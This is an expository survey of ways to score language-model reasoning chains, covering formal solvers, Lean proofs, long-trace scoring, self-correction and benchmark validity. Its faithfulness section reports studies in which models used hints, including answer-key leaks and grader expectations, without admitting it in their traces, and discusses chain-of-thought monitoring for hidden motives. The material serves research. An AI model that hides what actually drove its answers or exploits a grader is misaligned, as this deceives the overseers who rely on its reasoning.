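Much good reasoning isn't deductive. "Most birds can fly and this animal is a bird, so it can probably fly" is reasonable, but the premises could be true of a penguin. If the translation drops the word "probably", a solver will correctly reject the inference. If it also turns "most" into "all", the solver will accept the inference, but only because the translation added a false premise. Medical diagnosis and predictions raise the same problem, since the evidence usually leaves room for other explanations.

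A solver can check such reasoning if the chain states the probabilities. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. A chain then concludes that a patient with a positive test probably has the disease. The actual probability is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 = 0.09,

so the conclusion is wrong. This works because the claim about probability follows deductively from the numbers. Most chains don't give numbers, and a model that supplied them would be inventing premises. For these chains, a judge that asks how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion is more suitable than a test of strict validity.

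### Proof languages

In a proof language such as Lean, the model or a person writes the argument as code, and a checker accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of the language. Lean's checker only has to verify an existing proof, whereas a solver such as Z3 has to search for an answer and may not find one. By 2026, Lean had checked AI-written proofs of mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

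*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) adapts the idea to logic questions. The model writes each inference as a formula in Lean's notation, along with the statements it relies on and the rule it uses. In this format, the argument about Sydney would have two steps, shown here in words:

| Step | Relies on | Conclusion | Rule |
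|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Premise 2 | If parliament sits in Sydney, Sydney is the capital | Apply a general statement to one case |
| 2 | Premise 1 and step 1 | Sydney is the capital | From "if A then B" and A, conclude B |

This method combines premise linking with formal logic, so a failure can be traced to a particular step. However, the prompt gives the premises in formal notation, which avoids the hardest part of checking ordinary prose. A complete proof also needs much more detail than a normal explanation, so an argument may still be valid even if the model can't write a proof of it.

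### Wrong translations

A formal check can show with near certainty that a conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas mean the same as the prose. For example, the argument "Only members can vote. Ana is a member. So Ana can vote." is invalid because there may be other requirements, such as a minimum age. The correct translation of the first sentence is ∀x (CanVote(x) → Member(x)). If a model reverses the arrow, the formula means that every member can vote, and the solver accepts the argument.

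Two correct translations of the same sentence can also differ. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". One translation treats exams as separate things that students pass. Another uses a single predicate, PassedSomeExam, that can't express which exam a student passed. If a model translates one step the first way and the next step the second way, a valid inference between them will fail unless an extra premise connects the two. Settling on one list of predicates and their meanings before translating any steps reduces this problem.

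Published accuracy figures for translation can also be unreliable. Researchers often test a translation by checking whether the solver returns the expected verdict, but Brunello and colleagues point out that incorrect formulas can produce it too. FOLIO, one of the main datasets with expert translations, contains annotation errors that can substantially distort models' scores.

In Lean, a bad translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose the temperature is 3 degrees and falls by 5. The right answer is −2, but if the translation uses natural numbers, Lean will prove that the new temperature is 0, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0.

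One remedy is to translate the formula back into prose, translate that prose into logic again and have a solver check whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals a problem, but a model that makes the same mistake each time it translates into logic will pass. For important results, a person should compare the premises and the final statement with the original question. This is usually much less work than reading the whole proof, and the checker can verify the steps in between.

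## Scoring the long reasoning traces of current models

The scores described so far work best on chains of a few steps, but current models can write hundreds. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Their chain of thought, often called a reasoning trace, contains guesses, dead ends and corrections as well as the final argument. For *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues collected 1,920 traces that the open model Nemotron-3-Super wrote for 2026 AIME problems. The traces averaged about 13,000 tokens and 154 steps, compared with about three steps in MiCEval's data.

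### Getting the full trace

Some developers show users only a summary of the trace. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models with readable traces, only two of which, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini, were proprietary. Outside researchers sometimes get more access. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the raw traces of a large group of agents.

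Scoring a summary instead of the full trace causes problems for all four methods. If the summary leaves out a link between two entities, the knowledge-graph method finds a broken path even if the full trace contained the link. A judge model may approve an argument because the summary omits an error, and the summary can also omit a misreading of an image. Token probabilities, if the developer supplies them, would measure how predictable the summary's wording was.

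The text of the final answer can't replace the trace either. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions, then searched for words that referred to the hints. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of the reasoning.

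### Splitting the trace into steps

Most studies start a new step at every blank line. Wang and colleagues point out that this can split a derivation or a piece of code, and that it works poorly if a model seldom leaves blank lines. A language model could mark the steps instead, but its divisions may change from one run to the next, and it may alter the text. They start a new step only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence.

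Other researchers use larger units. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, first split traces at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections that each covered one subtask. Traces in their benchmark, DeltaBench, average 16 sections. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, trained the model that wrote the solutions to mark its own steps.

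How a trace is split into steps affects any score that treats a step as a unit. A step in the Nemotron traces averages 85 tokens, enough for several facts, but the knowledge-graph method would keep only one triple from it. Splitting the step into sentences would keep more of the facts but would also create steps such as "Let me check that", which match no triple.

Confidence signals are even more sensitive to how a trace is split into steps. Suppose four sentences of equal length have confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. If each sentence is a step, the signal drops by 0.4, and the "never dropping sharply" formula with a tolerance of 0.3 gives a score of 0. If each pair of sentences is a step, the signal rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and the score is 0.5. In their follow-up study, Mao and colleagues require consistent splitting within a task but don't specify a method. Thresholds tuned on sentences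 may therefore be wrong for paragraphs.

Multiplying all the token probabilities would not require steps but, like multiplying step scores, it penalises longer traces. If every token has a probability of 0.99, the product for 13,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁵⁷.

Long traces also worsen the trade-off between averaging the step scores and taking the lowest one. An average can hide one bad step, while a single false alarm can determine the lowest score. MiCEval's geometric mean is 0.89 for a trace with 153 steps scored at 0.9 and one at 0.2. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 79% of flawless traces of this length.

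### Errors that the model later corrects

Benchmarks for short chains often test only whether a judge can find the first error. In ProcessBench, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses, a judge must find the first faulty step or report that there is none. This makes sense if every later step depends on the mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explicitly assumes that later steps inherit an error, so the label applies to the whole trace up to that point.

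The assumption is false for a self-correcting trace. In the table, a model makes a subtraction error in the duck-egg problem and then identifies it. The third column applies two rules from Yang and colleagues. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake counts as incorrect. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach counts as correct.

| Step | Does the trace so far contain an error? | Label under the two rules | Does the step follow from its premises? |
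|---|---|---|---|
| Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs | No | Correct | Yes |
| That leaves 16 − 7 = 10 | Yes | Incorrect | No |
| She earns 10 × $2 = $20 | Yes | Incorrect | Yes |
| Wait, 16 − 7 is 9 | Yes | Correct | Yes |
| So she earns 9 × $2 = $18 | Yes | Correct | Yes |

First-error labels don't distinguish the last two steps from the third, so a scorer trained on them never learns to recognise a successful correction. The two new rules fix this, but they still mark the third step as incorrect, as do the labels in *Hard2Verify* and MiCEval.

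Yang and colleagues tested three existing step scorers on two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. Every step was correct in the first set, while the second contained mistakes that the model later corrected. Accuracy fell from 98% on the first set to 88% on the second for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM and from 79% to 27% for Math-Shepherd. The study counted a scorer as wrong when it rejected a corrected solution. A scorer meant to flag any false step should reject such a solution, so the drop partly reflects a difference in purpose.

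Their own scorer, trained with the new rules, reached an F1 score of 0.828 at identifying correct steps, compared with 0.768 for the best earlier scorer. Another scorer approved 99.4% of the correct steps, but only 61.3% of the steps it approved were correct. Its F1 score was 0.758, which suggests that approving every step would have done nearly as well as the best earlier scorer.

Corrections cause a different problem for automatic labels. A common method has a model continue the solution several times from each step, and marks the step as correct if any of these continuations reaches the right answer. "That leaves 10" could pass this test because the model often catches the mistake later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to detect and filter out continuations that succeed this way. The labels also depend on which model writes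 the continuations. Yang and colleagues found that two models agreed on only 79% of steps, and on fewer in longer solutions.

Whether a corrected error should count depends on the purpose of the score. To check the final argument, one can start from the answer and follow the premises backwards. The $18 depends on the 9 eggs, which depend on the 7 eggs used. Neither step uses the mistaken 10, so the argument is sound. Someone studying how often the model makes mistakes would still record the 10 as an error. A useful report would therefore count corrected errors separately from those the answer depends on.

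A single grade, like the one SocREval gives, can't distinguish a trace with a corrected slip from one with an unsupported conclusion. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still includes, as a baseline, a prompt that rates a whole trace from "very poor" to "excellent". The prompt covers five aspects, including relevance, unsupported assumptions and logical consistency, but both kinds of trace could be rated "adequate".

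The judges in *Reasoning Jury* instead list each defect with its location, an explanation and a severity from "neutral" to "fatal". In one olympiad solution, a model wrote that every root of a certain equation except 1 had an absolute value below 1. This is false even in the simplest case, r² + r − 2 = 0, which also has the root −2. The judge labelled the error fatal because the rest of the derivation relied on the claim.

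On the AIME traces, the panel found an average of 4.86 defects per trace with a wrong answer, 2.31 of them fatal, and 0.99 per trace with a right answer, 0.17 of them fatal. It flagged at least one defect above "neutral" in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Some of those 505 probably contain real errors that the model corrected or that didn't affect the answer. Others may be false alarms, and Wang and colleagues had no human labels for these traces to tell them apart.

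### Dead ends, length and self-correction

A trace that reaches a dead end fails the path-coherence test, because the model has to return to an earlier entity and start again. The knowledge-graph method also ignores negation. If a model rejects a true link by writing "Justin Bieber is not the child of Jeremy Bieber", the program would probably still match the step to the true triple, because the step names both entities.

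Jin and colleagues found that as traces about images grew longer, the attention weights of several models shifted from the image to the model's own text. These weights control how much each part of the input influences the next word. If a late description only repeats an early misreading, scoring it as a separate description step would count the same mistake twice.

Feng and colleagues measure dead ends directly. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph and mark the steps in branches that the reasoning model had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the number of these steps divided by the total, so a trace with 4 abandoned steps out of 16 scores 0.25. The fraction doesn't measure whether the reasoning is valid. A trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any branches scores 0, the best possible score, and a proof that works by ruling out possibilities might score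 badly even though it needs the branches it abandons.

The researchers generated 16 traces for each of 498 maths and science questions to test whether the failed-step fraction, length or self-checking predicts a right answer. They compared traces for the same question so that harder questions would not distort the results. For most models, shorter traces and traces with less checking of earlier work were more often right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on maths, where traces with more checking were more often right. A lower failed-step fraction predicted right answers for all ten models.

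In another test, they generated 64 traces for each 2025 AIME problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. This raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing at random. They also took traces that had ended in wrong answers and had the model continue from just before or just after an abandoned branch. DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 23.8% of the time with the last such branch removed and 9.7% with it left in. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 27.3% and 16.5%. An abandoned branch can therefore still mislead a model, although the experiment covered only traces that had already failed.

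Trace length is a less reliable guide in programming. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between the number of steps and success for one model (0.79), a weaker one for o3-mini (0.22) and little connection for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard tasks. Any rule that rewards short or long traces needs testing on the model and task it will be used for.

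Self-correction is also a poor sign of quality by itself, because many attempts achieve nothing. DeltaBench contains 1,236 traces in maths, programming, science and general reasoning. Human annotators recorded whether each section contained an error, helped to reach the answer, tried a new strategy or reflected on earlier work. About 68% of the reflections did not lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections were redundant. He et al. selected traces likely to contain errors, so ordinary traces probably have a higher share of useful reflections.

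Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, looked for early mistakes that the model never corrected. A "trap" is a wrong assumption or unjustified leap that shapes the rest of the trace, as opposed to a small slip in arithmetic. A judge model found traps in 89% of 484 failed maths traces, with rates from 93% for a model with 4 billion parameters to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate is high partly because the sample includes only failed traces, and a trace usually succeeds if the model corrects a serious mistake.

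The restart experiment is stronger evidence. GPT-OSS-20B reached the right answer 17.5% of the time when it restarted from just before the trap, but only 6.7% of the time when it restarted from a later attempt to check the work. Finding the original error therefore helps repair a trace, even though a first-error label isn't enough to score one.

Judges still struggle to find errors in long traces. The best model in the original DeltaBench tests, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 of 40.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. In 2026, a panel of three gpt-oss-120b judges built by Wang and colleagues had a balanced F1 of 61.5 on DeltaBench, about the same as GPT-5.4 and slightly above the 58.4 of Claude Opus 4.6. The panel scored 82.3 on *Hard2Verify*, where solutions average about nine steps. Length may explain much of the difference, but DeltaBench also covers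 more subjects and labels sections instead of steps.

### Testing faithfulness with hints

Even a perfect check of the steps would not establish faithfulness, meaning whether the written chain reflects what actually produced the answer. The most common test uses hints. A model answers a question with and without a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a judge checks whether the trace admits this:

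acknowledgement rate = traces that admit using the hint / answers that changed to the hinted one

If a hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the 40 traces mention using it, the rate is 25%. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. According to Young, they also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, the traces mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

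Young's larger study used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little connection with model size.

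The result depends heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method that accepted any trace containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three judge models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's metadata contains it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
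| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the same traces look either moderately or almost completely faithful, depending on the scoring method. A trace may mention the professor and then give a different reason for the answer. The keyword method counts the mention as an admission, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to classify traces by whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

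These differences make it hard to tell whether newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. The rate also excludes cases where the hint had no effect, so there is little evidence either way about a model that usually ignores hints.

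Some answers may also change to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where a random match is less likely. It includes only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint, which makes a changed answer easier to attribute to the hint than to the model's own errors.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace can leave out the hint and still reflect part of the real reasoning. In tests on three small models, they replaced the chains that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with rates of up to 60%. In those cases the chain had influenced the answer, but may not have described the influence accurately.

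They also sampled repeated answers to the same hinted question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that single chains are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, and a user who read only one chain would usually see no mention of it. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples made little difference.

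### Sound arguments that did not produce the answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which information in a prompt can reach the answer. It can pass through the written chain, or it can affect the answer directly, in which case even a sound chain is unfaithful.

Researchers produced such chains on purpose for *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) by giving a model the correct answer and asking for convincing step-by-step reasoning that led to it. The resulting argument could be sound even though the answer came first. Something similar can happen without such instructions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. It also cites studies in which chains tended to be more faithful when the model needed the reasoning to perform well.

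Conversely, a trace can help a model without being a valid argument. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on artificial word problems with up to 15 operations, whose solutions a program could check completely. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, but at 23 operations the share was 31.6%. Just over half of those invalid traces contained no errors in form or arithmetic, and almost all of these failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In one problem, for example, each marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so using the number of manatees in place of the number of glands would still give the right total.

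The researchers then trained other models on traces in which they had scrambled the first 30% of the sentences. These models learned to write scrambled text, so none of their traces passed the check. They still solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for models that wrote no trace. These models have only 124 million parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a trace can improve a model's answers without being valid.

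One reply to the faithfulness problem is that a written argument is worth checking however the model reached its answer. A proof still establishes its theorem if the mathematician guessed the result first. The reply also covers many hint experiments. A sound argument cannot lead to a wrong answer, so a reliable check of truth and validity would reject a chain that defended a wrong hint, even if the checker did not know about the hint. If the hint was right and the argument is sound, the reader has good reason to accept the answer.

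This works best for questions with one correct answer and premises that a reader can check. If a model recommends one of several reasonable job candidates, it could give a sound argument for its choice while leaving out the instruction or bias that decided it. The argument would then be a poor guide to how the model would choose among other candidates. People who monitor models for hidden motives still need evidence about what influenced the answer.

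A trace doesn't have to record every influence on a model to be useful for monitoring. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, and its experiments suggest that they might. METR treats the trace as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. On this view, a hint missing from the trace matters less when the model could easily use it without writing anything down, and a trace is most informative on tasks that the model can't do without the scratchpad.

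## Testing a scoring method before relying on it

A score can separate good chains from bad ones without measuring reasoning, because it may depend on the final answer, the wording or the length. Researchers can check for this by planting flaws in sound chains, comparing the score with a rule that uses only the answer, and comparing it with human labels for individual steps. A score meant for training needs a stricter test, since a model trained on it tends to learn to exploit the score's weaknesses.

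### Four test chains

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of the country where Sydney lies?" and four models answer as follows:

- **A, sound:** Sydney is in Australia. Australia's capital is Canberra. So the answer is Canberra.
- **B, false reason:** Sydney is in Australia. Australia's capital is Canberra, since a capital is always the largest city. So the answer is Canberra.
- **C, false premise:** Sydney is in New Zealand. New Zealand's capital is Wellington. So the answer is Wellington.
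- **D, facts reversed:** Australia's capital is Canberra. Sydney is in Australia. So the answer is Canberra.

The reason in B is false, and it wouldn't support Canberra even if it were true, because Sydney is much larger. In C, the conclusion follows from the two statements before it, but the first of them is false. D is as sound as A, because neither fact depends on the other.

The table illustrates the result each method should produce, deduced from its published procedure rather than measured in an experiment. MiCEval needs an image, so the last row assumes the question comes with a map showing Sydney in Australia.

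| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer alone | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Knowledge-graph matching | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Socratic judging | Depends on the judge, probably high | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge, probably low | Depends on the judge, probably high |
| Temporal logic on confidence | Unknown without confidence values | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
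| Description and reasoning labels | All correct | Error in reasoning | Error in description; conclusion also incorrect | All correct |

The results for knowledge-graph matching assume that the graph contains both facts about Australia. B passes because its second step names Australia and Canberra, and the program ignores the reason given. D fails because its first triple ends at Canberra and its second starts at Sydney. On these chains, the graph test gives a different result from checking just the answer only for D, where it rejects a sound argument. It would be more useful for catching other flaws, such as a right answer whose supporting facts don't connect.

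A judge's grade depends on the model and the prompt, so the only way to find out the grade is to run the judge. If a SocREval judge's own answer is Canberra, it has a reason to mark down C, but it will mark down B only if it also examines the explanation. This makes B the most informative of the four chains for testing a judge.

Confidence values come from the model that wrote the chain, so the text doesn't determine them. A model might assign a lower value to the claim that Sydney is in New Zealand, but if the values were the same in all four chains, the scores would also be the same.

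The last row follows the rules MiCEval's annotators used, which do distinguish B from C. A judge model applying MiCEval's criteria may give different ratings.

### Planting flaws in many chains

Testing a score on four chains can reveal a kind of flaw it misses, but measuring how often it fails takes hundreds of chains. A person or a program should first confirm that the starting chains are sound, and each altered copy should contain only one flaw.

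*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives a usable procedure for introducing flaws into reasoning chains about a picture and a written scenario. A judge model first rates how much the chain's verdict depends on each sentence. The procedure then selects an important sentence and deletes it, rewrites it to contradict an earlier one, or adds a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supports. It changes as little else as possible, and two annotators independently check a sample of the results.

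A judge's response to a wrong final answer should be tested separately from its response to a flawed chain. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) does this by corrupting the chain and the answer independently. One edit deletes the last quarter of the chain and puts the correct answer back at the end. Another changes only the final answer. A third replaces the correct value with the same wrong number throughout, so the chain consistently supports a wrong answer. A judge that rejects the changed answers but accepts the shortened chains is mostly checking answers.

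The same study compares each judge's verdicts on the original and altered versions of the same 720 solutions. This paired design is more sensitive than comparing two separate groups, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The usual test for paired verdicts, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed. Suppose a judge reads 100 pairs, accepts only the original in 18, accepts only the flawed copy in 2, and gives both versions the same verdict in the other 80. If the flaw had no effect, a split at least this uneven would be about as likely as getting at least 18 heads or at least 18 tails in 20 coin tosses, a probability of 0.0004.

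Some of the edits should be harmless, because a score that falls after any change isn't detecting flaws. Swapping two steps is a flaw if one relies on the other but harmless if neither does, as in chain D, so someone has to check each swap. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) includes swapped steps among its seven planted faults, and *FACT-E* (2026) includes "reordered logic" among its five.

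In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make both harmless and harmful edits to solutions of maths problems, then measured how the scores from two process reward models changed. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Average change, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
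| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Pairing the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both models correctly ignored the harmless changes. But the Qwen model gave almost the same scores when it was not given the question, so its score is weak evidence that a solution addresses the problem. It penalized unsupported assumptions heavily, while the Skywork model rarely penalized them.

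Part of that difference may arise because Qwen's model looks for the first error, whereas Skywork's estimates the chance of reaching the right answer. In one example, the inserted text assumes that two numbers are both greater than 20. The assumption is unsupported, but it doesn't affect the answer if no later step uses it.

The results for mismatched questions are less clear. According to the paper's text, Skywork's model is better at detecting them, but the table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen's model.

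### A baseline that sees only the answer

The simplest baseline passes a chain if its answer is right and fails it otherwise. It can do surprisingly well, for example on the data in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The dataset has 3,400 maths solutions from 12 open models, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. Experts looked for the first error in each. Every solution with a wrong answer contains an error, so the baseline misses only the flawed solutions with right answers. The table applies the baseline to the published counts.

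| Problems | Flawed solutions | Flawed solutions the baseline catches | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 207 | 96.6% | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH (competition) | 594 | 84.2% | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 75.6% | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 759 | 65.9% | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |
| All | 2,221 | 76.5% | 521 of 1,700 (30.6%) |

The baseline catches 76.5% of the flawed solutions and never rejects a flawless one, which corresponds to a Somers' D of 0.77. That is about the same as the 0.76 SocREval reached for logic errors on GSM8K. The two figures come from different chains, but they show that a method can reach a correlation of this size without reading the steps. The task in ProcessBench is to locate the first error, which the baseline can't do.

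The next step is to repeat the test using only chains with right answers. The baseline then gives every chain the same verdict, so its D falls to 0, and any D above 0 must come from something other than the answer. ProcessBench has 521 flawed and 1,179 flawless solutions with right answers. A method that approved all of them would be right 69% of the time, so accuracy alone is misleading here. The GSM8K part has only 7 flawed solutions with right answers, too few to be useful, so this test needs harder problems.

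Examples that combine a bad chain with a wrong answer can't replace this test. *FACT-E*, for instance, reports scores of 0.177 and 0.338 for chains with both logical errors and wrong answers, and about 0.8 for sound chains with right answers. A good measure of logic could produce these scores, but the answer-only baseline would also separate the two groups.

A model that is good at choosing right answers also isn't necessarily good at finding errors. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven process reward models by how well they detected faulty steps and by how often they picked a right answer from eight candidates. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (Somers' D = −0.05). Math-Shepherd was the worst of the seven at detecting errors but second best at picking answers. This evidence is limited because the models all picked right answers between 72.7% and 75.1% of the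 time, so small random differences could have changed their order.

### Human labels and the ceiling they set

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a score also needs testing on models' own errors, labelled by people. To label errors for ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics, who first had to pass an exam. Even these experts hesitated over olympiad problems, so the researchers gave them the reference solutions.

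Three experts looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of the five experts agreed. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 96% of the flawless ones from GSM8K but only 48% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH.

This rule makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the solutions that are hardest to judge. A score may therefore do worse in ordinary use than on the benchmark.

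Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when most steps are correct. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of steps as correct and agree on 90% of the steps. If they marked steps at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.44, which is much weaker agreement than 90% appears to be. For a benchmark of errors, it also helps to report how often the annotators agreed that a particular step was wrong.

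Label errors limit how high a method can score. Song and colleagues checked a tenth of PRMBench's planted flaws by hand and found just over 92% of the changes correct. If the labels for the remaining 8% are wrong, a perfect scorer would appear to fail on those problems. Human volunteers scored 83.8 on the benchmark's main measure. A method that scores far above them may have learned patterns specific to GPT-4o, which planted the flaws.

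Annotators also need a rule for steps that are true but poorly justified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. A stricter rule marks the first unjustified step as an error, even if its result is true. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter rule in *LeanPRM*, with labels from the proof checker Lean. Claude models wrote each step of a proof both in prose and as Lean code. If Lean rejected a step and a second model judged the reason to be mathematical, that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

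Such labels can be unreliable. In one audit, Claude Opus 5 acted as judge and read 47 proofs labelled as incorrect, without seeing the labels. It found no error in 20 of them. In many cases, the mathematics was fine and only the Lean code had failed. The researchers then removed the types of failure that mostly came from the code, but the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in the two largest remaining categories. The judge could also be wrong, so these figures measure how often it disagreed with the labels rather than a known error rate.

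A label's name can be misleading too. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, turned computer programs for visual tasks into reasoning chains and labelled the steps for relevance, logic and attributes, such as whether the program identified an object correctly. A step counted as relevant if its code ran without errors, whether or not it helped answer the question. GPT-4o matched these relevance labels 82.2% of the time but the logic labels only 54.7%. The labels were 83% similar to human ones, so small differences between scorers may not mean much.

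### Benchmarks and current scores

ProcessBench and PRMBench are good starting points because together they cover natural errors (ProcessBench) and planted ones (PRMBench). PRMBench contains 6,216 problems and 83,456 labelled steps. GPT-4o planted the errors by altering correct solutions in eight ways, including adding redundant or circular steps, contradicting an earlier step and leaving out a necessary condition. A ninth category contains alternative correct solutions, to test whether a scorer wrongly rejects them.

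Song and colleagues tested 25 process reward models and prompted language models on these flaws. The best scored 68.8 in early 2025, compared with 83.8 for humans and 50 for random guessing. GPT-4o was better at detecting steps that contradicted established facts (72.0) than missing conditions (62.5) or redundancy (57.0).

Many of the scorers approved too many faulty steps. ReasonEval-7B was right about 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the faulty ones, while GPT-4o was right about 82.9% and 58.2%. A single overall score hides this difference. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead reports precision (the share of flagged steps that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong steps that are flagged) on Hard2Verify.

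Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested newer models. In the next table, the ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of how often the judge finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it approves a flawless one. The PRMBench score is the share of problems in which the judge finds the first error. The last two columns average the accuracy on good and bad solutions, so they can't be compared with the earlier Hard2Verify scores for individual steps.

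| Judge | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human labels | 83.0 | 43.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.9 | 47.4 | 72.8 | 66.4 |

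ProcessBench and PRMBench no longer separate strong judges from weak ones well. On PRMBench, the small open model Qwen3-8B did as well as Claude Opus 5. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024, higher than any of the newer models here, although the prompts differed.

The labels probably explain part of this. About a quarter of PRMBench's problems contain redundant or circular steps, and a judge that has to mark steps as correct or incorrect may reasonably approve a true statement that only repeats an earlier one. The models' scores still differ clearly on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, which contain longer proofs of olympiad-level problems.

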